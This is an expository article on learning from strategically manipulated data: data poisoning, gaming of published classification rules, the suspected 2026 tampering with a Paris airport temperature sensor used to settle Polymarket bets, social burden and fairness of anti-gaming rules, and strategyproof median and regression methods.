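# Learning from Strategic Signals: Manipulated Training Data and Behaviour That Changes After Deployment

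## What standard learning assumes and how people break it

A strategic signal is data whose producer has a stake in what someone else will conclude or decide from it. Loan applications, product reviews, tax returns and clicks on a website can be strategic signals, and computer systems now learn from all of them. The study of such signals draws on machine learning, economics and computer security. Strategic signals create two difficulties that ordinary machine learning assumes do not arise. People may shape the data from which a system learns, and they may also behave differently once the system is in use, so that what it learned no longer fits them.

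### Learning from examples

Most systems that predict or classify are built with supervised learning, in which a program fits a rule to past cases with known answers. Each case has features, written x, which the system sees, and an outcome, written y, which it has to predict. For a forecast of tomorrow's highest temperature in a city, the features might be today's temperature, pressure, wind and cloud cover, and the outcome is the highest temperature recorded tomorrow. A loss function assigns a number to each error. With squared loss, a forecast that is two degrees off has a loss of 4 and one that is five degrees off has a loss of 25, so one large error outweighs several small ones.

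Some cases are common and others rare. Paris has many mild April days and few hot ones, and certain patterns of pressure and wind tend to come before a warm afternoon. The data-generating distribution, D, is the whole set of these probabilities: how often each combination of features and outcome arises in the world. A model with adjustable numbers θ is good to the extent that its risk is low, where risk means its average loss on D:

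Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)]

Here z = (x, y) is a random case from D, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over all such cases.

Nobody knows D, so the developer takes a sample of n cases, say ten years of daily records, and picks the θ that minimises the average loss on it, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ). This works because an average over many independent draws from D comes close to the average over D itself. To catch a model that merely reproduces its sample, the developer keeps some records out of training and measures the loss on them afterwards. A low loss on those records is good evidence of a low loss in use, provided that the cases in use come from the same D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of models that influence what they predict, that the usual formulation treats the data-generating process as immutable, whatever the model predicts.

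Weather forecasting nearly meets the condition. The weather does not respond to forecasts and has no incentive to mislead forecasters, so the last decade's records are a fair sample of next year's weather. They are not a perfect sample, because the climate is warming and weather services move and replace their instruments. But these changes are mostly gradual or documented, so forecasters can correct for them.

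### Two ways the assumption fails

People who gain or lose from a system's output can manipulate the sample before training. Suppose a system learns from customer reviews which restaurants are good. An owner who posts fifty glowing reviews under invented names pulls the sample away from D, which shifts the fitted θ. The usual test does not catch this because the test records come from the same reviews and contain the same kind of fakes, so the model passes even though its rating of the restaurant is wrong.

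A rule learned from an honest sample can also fail after deployment. Suppose a bank finds that 95 of every 100 past borrowers with savings above €5,000 repaid, against 80 of every 100 with less, and decides to lend only above that line. Applicants learn of the rule, and for every 100 who had the savings all along, 50 others now borrow the money from a relative for a week so that it shows on a statement. These 50 still repay at the old rate of 80 in 100. In total, 95 + 40 = 135 of the 150 borrowers repay, and the bank's default rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

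Those 50 applicants are gaming the rule: they change the feature that the bank sees and leave alone the quality that it is trying to predict. An applicant who spends a year paying off debts, and so becomes likelier to repay, also ends up with better features, but by improvement, a change in the underlying quality itself. The bank has no reason to mind that. (Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers whose subjects alter their features, at a cost, to get the decision they want.)

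A prediction can change the outcome even when nobody is trying to deceive the model. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore shows it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who give both examples, explain that testing in advance is of little use here because the existing data generally carry no information about how a model will perform once its own deployment has shifted the data.

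| | Who acts | When | On what | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped training data | People with a stake in the model | Before training | The sample | A model that favours them |
| Changed features | People whom the model judges | After deployment | Their own features | A better decision |
| Changed outcomes | People whom the prediction reaches | After deployment | The outcome | Their ordinary aims |
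| Random noise | Nobody | Any time | Single readings | None |
| Unrelated drift | The world at large | Any time | The distribution D | None that involves the model |
| Sabotage | An attacker | Before or after | Whatever does harm | A model that fails |

The problems in the lower half of the table can look similar in a dataset but need different remedies. Random noise mostly cancels out. If a thermometer's readings scatter by 0.3 °C around the true temperature, the mean of 100 independent readings is off by about 0.03 °C, because the error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Strategic errors lean in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. If 100 people each overstate a figure by 2 because a higher figure benefits them, the mean is 2 too high, and it stays 2 too high when ten thousand more people with the same incentive are added.

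The test for drift is whether the data would have shifted anyway if the developer had deployed a different model or none. A warming climate passes this test, and so does a recession that makes all kinds of borrowers default more often. Retraining on recent data largely corrects for this kind of change, but it may not correct for gaming, because the retrained model gives people a new rule to respond to. In practice, drift and gaming occur together. If a bank publishes its lending rule and defaults then rise in a year when unemployment also rose, the bank can't tell from the default rate alone how much of the increase its rule caused.

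Security researchers use the term data poisoning when somebody plants or alters training data to make the resulting model behave as they wish, whether for profit or simply to cause damage. A saboteur wants the model to have a high risk and hardly cares which mistakes it makes, whereas the restaurant owner wants one particular mistake and may be content for the system to be right about every other restaurant in town. This difference matters for defence because an operator can remove the owner's motive, for instance by giving new accounts no weight, but may have no payoff to take away from someone who only wants damage.

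### Morgenstern, Goodhart and Lucas

Economists ran into these difficulties long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not by themselves forecast the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his reasoning, a forecast with enough authority and reach sets off economic activity that changes what was being forecast. Morgenstern distinguished social events, which forecasts affect, from natural events, which they don't. He thought this problem was fundamental, but in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can in principle account for its own effect and still come true.

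In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Suppose that bank lending has always moved with total spending. If a central bank then caps bank lending to hold spending down, borrowers go to lenders outside the cap, and bank lending no longer tracks total spending. The common version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

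In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect such failures routinely. Economists at the time estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of a new policy. But the data recorded decisions that people had made under the old policy, based on what they expected under it. One of his examples was the link between inflation and unemployment. He argued that rising prices had raised output because producers mistook a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. If a government created inflation on purpose to raise employment, producers would come to expect it, and the link would fade. The fitted equation goes out of date simply because the policy changes which decisions are sensible, without anyone cheating or faking a number. Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions themselves, hoping that tastes and costs stay the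 same when policy changes.

Goodhart's and Lucas's arguments both concern economic policy. An episode at a Paris airport suggests that Morgenstern's distinction, which would exempt weather from such problems, is drawn in the wrong place, at least for data that people can tamper with.

### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events. In the spring of 2026 it offered daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris, settled by readings from a Météo-France station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The readings jumped by about 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and about 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the maximum for its day. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on 15 April the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9 °C, then climbed to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes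 while the humidity plunged. By about ten o'clock the reading had returned to its level before the jump, according to the hourly account in The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*.

Bets on the two days came to about $1.4 million, and the volume on each day was more than double the usual volume for Paris that month. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, about 180 times the stake. The other bettors must have thought the day's result was almost certain. Accounts of the winning bet differ slightly. The Straits Times reports that a trader bet that 18 °C would not be the day's highest reading, whereas *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse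 and Baudier Kim, describes a winning bet on 22 °C and another on 6 April that paid $14,000.

The case for tampering is circumstantial but fairly strong. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm cited by NPR, found that no other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April, which makes a mass of warm air an unlikely cause. The drop in humidity fits a heat source close to the sensor, because heating air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, though a pocket of warm dry air would have the same effect. Météo-France complained to the airport police of tampering with an automated data processing system, and told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the sensor data. No culprit or method has been publicly identified. The hair dryer and cigarette lighter mentioned in much of the coverage are guesses from internet forums.

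The prosecutor's office in Bobigny, near the airport, first handled the case. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and handed it to the national office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July notice from ANJ, the French gambling regulator. In it, ANJ wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". ANJ's president had just ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's site. Polymarket (2026) replied that it would challenge the block in the French courts and was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. It was still contesting the ban on 21 August, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026). Prosecutors do not appear to have announced an arrest or a charge over the suspected tampering.

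If someone did heat the sensor, this was a clear case of gaming, because it changed the reading without changing the weather. The bet's design made this easy. A daily maximum depends on a single moment, so a few minutes of heat were enough to raise it by 3.1 °C, from 18.8 to 21.9. If the bet had used the day's mean temperature, a full hour of readings five degrees too warm would have raised the result by only about 0.2 °C. If it had used the median of the maxima at three stations, heating one sensor could not have raised the result above the higher of the other two maxima. Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April, but a single sensor still decided the bets.

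None of this required a machine-learning model, but a developer who later trained a forecasting model on the station's uncorrected archive would include two warm April evenings that probably never happened in its training data. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's readings for take-offs and landings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly to Météo-France, told The Straits Times that he watches the station because his firm certifies insurance policies there that pay out when the weather meets set conditions, without proof of loss. Holders of such policies have a stake in the readings even if nobody bets on them.

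Morgenstern was right that a forecast doesn't change the weather, and no forecast warmed the air at the airport. But a learner works from readings of the weather, and people can alter those at the instrument, in the record or at publication. Whether the data are safe therefore depends on whether anyone gains from a false reading, and very little on whether the subject is natural or social. Shoe sizes are facts about people, but a model that predicts them from height faces little risk of manipulated data, because hardly anyone profits from a wrong shoe size.

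Older cases of weather betting support this, and they don't depend on the outcome of a French investigation. *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026), by the historian Jamie Pietruska in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a newspaper's view that monsoon betting in nineteenth-century India gave "no opportunity for cheating", because nobody could make it rain and everybody could see whether it had. When a gauge or a printed table settled the bet, people tried to tamper with it. The New York Times reported in 1871 that speculators sometimes blocked the pipes. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature record, and some in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers. The Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures on it.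 In 1929 its chief said it would keep publishing the temperatures because the public needed them.

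## Theory of gaming a known rule

Anyone who wanted to warm the Paris thermometer had to get near it, but a loan applicant already supplies much of the information the bank sees about him. Strategic classification looks for the rule that performs best when applicants know it and respond to it whenever doing so leaves them better off.

### The game

Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer framed the problem in 2011 as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. Most later work starts from the version in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper opens with the finding that pupils from homes with many books do well at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books to get their children in.

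The learner publishes a rule f, where f(x) = 1 means acceptance and f(x) = 0 means rejection. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and acceptance is worth b to her. Her best response is

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ b·f(x′) − c(x, x′) ]

So she stays put if the rule already accepts her. Otherwise she finds the cheapest features that would pass, and moves there if the price is not above b. The learner knows the cost function and can anticipate all this. Its aim is to choose the f that maximises

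Pr[ f(Δ(x)) = h(x) ], with x drawn from D

where h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features. Ordinary learning would maximise the same expression with x in place of Δ(x). Since h depends only on the original features, the model counts every change as gaming, and nobody in it becomes a better borrower by trying.

Suppose that applicants with a score of 600 or more repay and the rest do not. A loan is worth €50 to an applicant, each faked point costs €1, and applicants who would exactly break even fake the points. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone with a true score of 550 or more will reach it and get a loan. If it publishes 650, only applicants with a true score of 600 or more will reach it, so the bank sorts everyone correctly. But applicants between 600 and 650, who would repay, then have to pay for points they didn't need when the cutoff was 600. The table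 gives the results for applicants spread evenly between 500 and 700.

| Published cutoff | Lowest original score that gets a loan | Wrong decisions | Average cost of reaching the cutoff for qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | 25% | €0 |
| 625 | 575 | 12.5% | €3.10 |
| 650 | 600 | 0% | €12.50 |
| 675 | 625 | 12.5% | €28.10 |

### When a learner can compute a good rule

With a single score, the bank only has to try out cutoffs. Hardt and colleagues prove that many harder-looking problems reduce to this one. Their condition is that the cost function is separable, meaning that it has the form

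c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

Here one term of the cost, c₂, depends only on the features a person ends up with, and the other depends only on the features she started with. Buying books fits this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. People who need to change their features to be accepted choose the passing features with the lowest c₂, so the learner can replace any rule with a cutoff on c₂ without changing who gets accepted. The algorithm takes a sample of people with known correct decisions, works out who would find it worth the cost to reach each candidate cutoff, and keeps the cutoff with the fewest mistakes. With enough examples, this cutoff is very likely to be almost as accurate as the best possible rule. This holds even when the correct decisions follow a pattern that a computer could not learn efficiently if people did not change their features.

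The guarantee is only relative to the best possible rule, though. If faking took no effort or money, everyone could pass any cutoff, and the best rule would be to accept everyone or no one.

For general costs the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. It stays hard even if the learner knows the correct decision for every person and the costs behave like ordinary distances. Costs that are the minimum of several separable ones fall between the two cases. They arise, for example, when a person can choose whichever of k ways to fake has the lowest cost. The running time then grows exponentially with k, so the method is practical only when k is small. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from this hardness and turns to the weaker aim of finding a local optimum, which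 is a rule that no small change would improve.

Levanon and Rosenfeld's *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) replaces the abrupt decision to fake or not with a smooth approximation, so that standard training methods can take people's responses into account. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), Podimata notes that the method has been tested in experiments but has no theoretical guarantees, and that the smoothness may not hold in the situations that motivated the theory.

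### Who pays for accuracy

The last column of the table shows the social burden, a term from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). It is the minimum that each person who deserves acceptance would have to spend to get it, averaged over all such people.

B₊(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given that y = 1 ]

They prove that the pattern in the table holds generally if costs rise with the likelihood of a good outcome. As the cutoff rises above the one that would be best without gaming, accuracy increases to a peak and then falls. Raising the cutoff never reduces the burden on good borrowers, and a bank that gains accuracy by guarding against gaming always increases it. Earlier work had mostly recommended the most accurate cutoff, which is also the most burdensome one a bank could have reason to choose.

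Milli and colleagues argue that many cases call for something in between. An aid agency that distributes supplies after a disaster has to guard against false claims because its supplies are limited. But a demanding test places the greatest burden on the people the agency wants to help, who may find it very hard to change the information used to judge them. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method lets a developer set this trade-off during training.

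Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), count only the effort that qualified people actually spend. By their measure, cutoffs of 650 and 675 are equally costly in the loan example, at €12.50 per qualified applicant. At 675, however, a quarter of the qualified applicants spend nothing because they have given up on the loan. The social burden also includes what acceptance would have cost them, so it more than doubles.

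### Unequal costs

Now suppose that a faked point costs some applicants €2 and others 50 cents. With a cutoff of 650, a qualified applicant at 620 who pays the higher price would have to spend €60 to get a loan worth €50, so she gives up. An unqualified applicant at 560 who pays the lower price spends €45 and gets the loan. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) discusses such differences in the SAT, an American college entrance test, where families with money can pay for preparation courses and repeat sittings.

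They prove that the bank can't solve the problem with any single cutoff for everybody. A cutoff of 625 would sort the high-cost group correctly, and 700 would do so for the low-cost group. Cutoffs outside this range only add errors. Within it, the only errors are giving loans to unqualified people from the low-cost group and denying them to qualified people from the high-cost group.

If the two groups are equally large, their scores are evenly spread and both kinds of error cost the bank the same, the total number of errors doesn't depend on the cutoff. At a cutoff of s, the bank wrongly accepts low-cost applicants across a band 700 − s points wide and wrongly rejects high-cost applicants across a band s − 625 points wide. The two widths always add up to 75. This tie depends on a constant price per point. Hu and colleagues show that if each further point costs more than the last, the cutoff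 that suits the low-cost group produces the fewest errors.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the group with higher costs can leave both groups worse off. In the loan example, suppose the bank minds losing a good borrower slightly more than making a bad loan, and so uses a cutoff of 625. It then subsidises the high-cost group, halving their price to €1 a point. The cutoff that sorts this group correctly is now 650, so the bank moves there. A high-cost applicant at 620 used to spend €10 on 5 points and now spends €30 on 30 points. An applicant at exactly 600 still pays €50, and nobody in the group gains. Low-cost applicants have to buy up to 25 more points, and those between 525 and 550 lose their loans. Only the bank benefits, and only if avoiding bad loans saves it more than the subsidy costs.

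Milli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about burden. If two groups have the same scores but every change costs one group κ times as much, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden of the lower-cost group, so it widens as the cutoff rises. A gap can also appear when costs are equal. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, and so to need larger increases to meet a higher cutoff. The difference in scores was observed, but the data do not include the cost of raising a score, so Milli and colleagues assumed a fixed cost per point and tried several values. Their figures for the gap therefore illustrate the theory but do not measure the burden on real borrowers.

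### Gaming and improvement

The example so far assumes that every extra point is fake. If applicants instead raise their scores by paying off debts, and become as reliable as their new scores indicate, the bank should leave its cutoff at 600. Everyone who starts at 550 or above will then reach 600 and repay. The bank sees the same scores on the day of the application either way, but with a cutoff of 600, 25 per cent of its decisions are wrong if the points are fake and none are wrong if they are real. The bank also has more room for error in setting the cutoff when the improvement is real. Any cutoff from 600 to 650 would accept only people who repay, and everyone who was qualified at the start could still reach it.

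People can usually either game a rule or improve what it is meant to measure, and the rule affects which they choose. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student who divides his time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. Suppose that an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating than by studying. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so he gains most by studying, even though it is the slower way to raise either mark alone.

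This stops working if cheating and copying become too easy. If each brings 5 points an hour, the student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same two marks and have 12 minutes left over. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make him study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of swap is the only obstacle. They also prove that if some rule that rewards better features can induce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too, and that an efficient algorithm finds the weights. However, the teacher has to know how much each activity adds to each mark, which is hard to know for cheating.

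*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to pass-or-fail decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student always wants a higher mark, but people in the 2025 model want only to pass with reasonably high probability, so where the cutoff is set matters as well as the weights. These people may also misunderstand the rule or not know which features affect the outcome, so someone who sincerely wants to improve can work on the wrong thing.

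The designer faces the same difficulty. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and improve. If contributing builds skill, the policy produces better engineers. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, the company will get more contributions and no more skill. Both explanations can fit the same hiring records. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule brings about as

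I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality that the learner cares about. This makes improvement a causal effect, like the effect of a drug on the patients who take it.

They then prove that anyone who could reliably design rules for improvement could also discover causes. Suppose a program takes data and costs and returns either a rule that produces improvement or the answer that none exists. It is given data on contributions and skill, with costs set so that people can change only their contributions. Contributions must affect skill if the program returns a rule, and skill must affect contributions if it finds that none exists. Repeating this for every linked pair of variables would reveal the direction of every cause. Observational data can't settle these directions in general, so no such program can work from observational data alone. The proof assumes that no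 hidden common cause lies behind the variables and that changing a cause can always improve its effect.

A rule based entirely on a non-causal feature can still produce improvement. Miller and colleagues also construct a case where this happens, because changing that feature alone is harder than changing it together with a real cause of the outcome. Exams can work this way. A mark doesn't cause knowledge, but learning the subject may be the easiest way to raise the mark. The designer therefore needs to know how hard each feature is to change, as well as which features cause the outcome.

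The result doesn't make the task hopeless, because a company can run an experiment. It could, for instance, reward contributions in some offices and then test skills in all of them. Podimata reports that Shavit and colleagues found efficient methods for linear models in 2020 by letting the learner try out rules and observe how people respond. The result also applies to the theory of social burden. Milli and colleagues assume cost functions that are low for changes that don't affect a person's prospects and high for changes that improve them, and Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a function also requires causal knowledge.

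### Unknown costs and imperfect responses

A bank rarely knows how much applicants pay to fake a point. If it assumes €1 and the true cost is 50 cents, its cutoff of 650 admits everyone whose true score is at least 550. If the true cost is €2, it rejects good borrowers with true scores between 600 and 625. Podimata describes work by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), who show that a learner who commits to one assumed cost has no useful guarantee unless the guess is exactly right. Their method instead minimises the worst error over a range of possible costs. A bank that knows only that the cost lies between 50 cents and €2 would choose a cutoff of 662.5. It would then misjudge applicants across a range of at most 37.5 points, compared with up to 50 points at a cutoff of 650.

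Some evidence suggests that using a rough estimate of the costs of gaming works better than ignoring it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function meant to reflect the revenue spammers lose by changing their messages. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the model had substantial errors and there was only a little gaming. But they built the cost function themselves, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors around their own estimate of what spammers lose.

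People also misjudge rules. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt criticise the assumption of exact best responses. Podimata summarises their finding as brittleness, meaning that standard methods can fail when people depart even somewhat from the assumed behaviour. The loan example has this weakness. With a cutoff of 650, the model predicts that no applicant will report a score between 600 and 650, because everyone in that range moves up to exactly 650.

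As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose noisy response, in which each person best-responds to a slightly distorted version of the rule. Suppose that half the applicants think the cutoff is 10 points higher than it is and half think it is 10 points lower. With a true cutoff of 650, many qualified applicants raise their scores only to 640 and are rejected, and the share of wrong decisions rises from 0 to 15 per cent. With a true cutoff of 600, the share falls from 25 to 10 per cent, because half of the unqualified applicants who would have raised their scores to 600 now stop at 590. The 650 cutoff, which made no errors when applicants responded exactly, now does worse than the 600 cutoff, which ignores gaming, and it also places a heavier burden on good borrowers.

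Podimata describes a method by Chen and colleagues (2020) that assumes less about people. It requires only that nobody can move their features further than a fixed distance, whether or not the move is sensible.

### Whether to publish the rule

Organisations often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues object that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Both objections assume that a secret rule would protect the learner if it stayed secret, but this is not always true.

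Ghalme and colleagues (2021), as Podimata recounts, define the price of opacity as the learner's error when people have to guess the rule minus its error when they know it. They find that the price can be positive or negative. Both cases occur in the example of the misjudged cutoff, if the bank's secrecy causes the 10-point errors. Secrecy lowers the bank's error by 15 percentage points at a cutoff of 600 and raises it by 15 at 650. It helps the bank that has not prepared for gaming but harms the one that has, because the prepared bank set its cutoff expecting good borrowers to know how far to raise their scores.

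A learner can also publish a random rule. Suppose the probability of getting a loan rises gradually from 0 at a score of about 575 to 1 at about 625, by slightly less than 2 percentage points for each point of score. Faking a point then costs an applicant €1 and brings slightly less than €1 in expected benefit, so nobody fakes. The bank makes about 6 per cent wrong decisions, half as many as with a fixed cutoff of 625, and good borrowers spend nothing. A fixed cutoff of 650 would still be more accurate here, but Braverman and Garg show that in some settings the most accurate rule has to be random. Podimata notes that such rules can cause legal problems. Many applicants would probably also object to being refused a loan at random.

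The learner can also disclose its rule partially. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people start with shared beliefs about which rule the learner uses, and the learner can narrow these down, for example by naming several rules, one of which is real. According to Podimata, a learner that carefully chooses what to release can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to game the rule.

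*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a learner that updates its rule as people arrive one at a time. If the learner hides the current rule, people respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, as when students go by the admission cutoffs of past years. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, which is less than 1. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the learner's mistakes by either 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or k, the largest number of different original feature sets that people can disguise as the same one.

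The factor k arises because the learner finds out less after a mistake when the rule is hidden. When the rule is public, a person who can't pass has no reason to change anything, so the learner sees his real features. When the rule is hidden, he may change them in the false hope of passing, and the learner can't tell which of k possible starting points he moved from.

These are worst-case results for learning methods that use no randomness, in a setting where some available rule would make no mistakes. They show that hiding a rule is not always the safe choice, but they don't show that publishing it does little harm to any particular organisation. Researchers in Kenya have measured that harm with real users.

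## Theory of reports that steer what is learned

The applicants in the loan example respond to a cutoff that already exists. People can also act earlier, by choosing what to report to the learner before it sets its rule. Suppose three people, whose true numbers are 2, 4 and 9, each report a number to a learner that publishes one estimate. Each person wants the estimate to be as close as possible to his true number. If the learner publishes the mean and everyone is honest, the estimate is 5. But the person whose number is 9 can report 21, which raises the mean to (2 + 4 + 21)/3 = 9, the estimate he wants. If the learner instead publishes the median, which is the middle report, the estimate is 4 whether he reports 9 or 21.

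### The median and its price

When the estimate is the median, the person at 9 can't gain by misreporting. Any report of 4 or more leaves the median at 4, and a lower one pulls it down, away from 9. The person at 2 can't gain either, because he can only leave the median at 4 or raise it, and the person at 4 already has what he wants. The same holds for any number of people. Someone above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which moves the median further from him.

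A learning method is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is also group strategyproof, which means that no group can misreport in a way that helps one of its members and hurts none. With an even number of people, the method must fix in advance which of the two middle reports to use, because averaging them would again let people gain by exaggerating.

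Few other rules have this property. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) recounts a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that if a strategyproof rule for a single number treats all people alike, it takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, known as phantoms. With three people and four phantoms at 5, the estimate is always 5. With the same three people, but two phantoms below every possible report and two above, the rule is the ordinary median.

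The mean looks even worse when all three people exaggerate. If the learner accepts only reports from 0 to 10, they settle on reports of 0, 2 and 10, where nobody can do better by changing his report alone. All three reports are false, and their mean is 4. If the learner accepts reports up to 20, they settle on 0, 0 and 20, and the mean is 6.7. The estimate therefore depends on a limit unrelated to the true numbers. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, point out that a learner could get the same result from honest reports by computing for itself what people's lies would have led to. So getting honest reports need not make the estimate less accurate than it would be under a manipulated rule.

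The median is less accurate than the mean of honest reports. The squared distances from 2, 4 and 9 add up to 26 for the mean and 29 for the median. At worst, the median almost doubles this sum, when slightly more than half of the people hold one number and the rest hold another. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) proves that no strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee a better result than the median on a line, whether the learner cares about total distance or gives large errors extra weight.

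The median also wastes some information when every report is honest. If the reports are measurements scattered around a true value in a bell curve, the learner needs about 57 per cent more of them to be as precise with the median as with the mean. Sometimes the median is the wrong quantity to estimate. If three shops need 2, 4 and 9 crates, the warehouse should send out 15, but three times the median is 12.

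### From one number to a line

The fashion chain Zara predicted weekly demand partly from requests by its shop managers. Dekel and colleagues cite evidence that managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected that the warehouse would run short. Such predictions use regression, which fits a function f to predict an outcome y from features x. In the simplest version, each person holds one data point. The features are public, so each person can misreport only y, and wants the prediction at their own point to be close to their true y.

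Dekel and colleagues prove that the learner can keep the median's protection by minimising the total absolute error, Σ|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. This extends the median, which is the single number with the smallest total absolute error. A point above the line pulls it upwards equally hard at any distance, so a person whose true value lies above the line gains nothing by exaggerating.

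With squared error, a report pulls harder on the estimate the farther away it is. If two people hold 2 and 0, the best single estimate is 1, and the person who holds 2 can move it to 2 by reporting 4. Dekel and colleagues show that every convex loss whose slope grows without limit has this flaw, unless the function is flexible enough to fit any set of values exactly. People can also manipulate a loss that grows more slowly than distance. If the learner minimises the sum of the square roots of the distances to 1, 2, 4 and 6, it chooses 2. The person who holds 6 can raise this to 4 by understating their value as 4.

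Other strategyproof rules for a single number fail when the learner fits a line. For example, nobody gains by lying if the learner publishes the 40th percentile of the reports instead of the median, but Chen and colleagues construct a case in which somebody does gain under quantile regression, the corresponding method for lines. They also found a mistake in an earlier proof by Perote and Perote-Peña, who had proposed methods based on the median angle between pairs of points. In one counterexample, the honest data give the flat line y = 1, and a person at x = 4 has a true value of 3. He reports 1.8, and the line tilts to pass through his report. By lowering his report, he has brought the line closer to 3. This could never work with a single number, because the estimate can only rise or fall, not tilt.

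Chen and colleagues fix this by sorting people into groups before anyone reports. With one feature x, the learner puts people with low x in a left group and people with high x in a right group. It then chooses the line that makes the median gap between report and line zero in both groups. If some people lie and the line changes, the old and new lines cross at most once, so at least one group is entirely on one side of the crossing. Suppose the new line is higher for everyone in that group. For the median gap there to stay zero, someone whose true value was on or below the old line must have misreported it. That person is now further from the line than before, so any lies that change the line hurt at least one of the liars.

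With d features, the method needs d + 1 groups that are separable from one another in every combination. Chen and colleagues did not know whether such groups can always include a reasonable share of the people when there are two or more features. If they cannot, a few people may determine the whole fit.

The accuracy lost to strategyproofness is also less certain than when estimating a single number. For some arrangements of the features, every strategyproof method has at least twice the squared error of ordinary least squares in the worst case. Minimising absolute error guarantees only that the squared error is at most n times the best possible, where n is the number of people. Chen and colleagues left open whether any strategyproof method has a better guarantee.

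### Several numbers, or several data points each

Suppose three people divide a budget among three projects, and each wants the whole budget to go to a different project, so their ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the learner takes the median for each project separately, every project gets 0. This coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for people who care about straight-line distance, but its total distance from the three ideals is 3, compared with 2.45 for an equal split.

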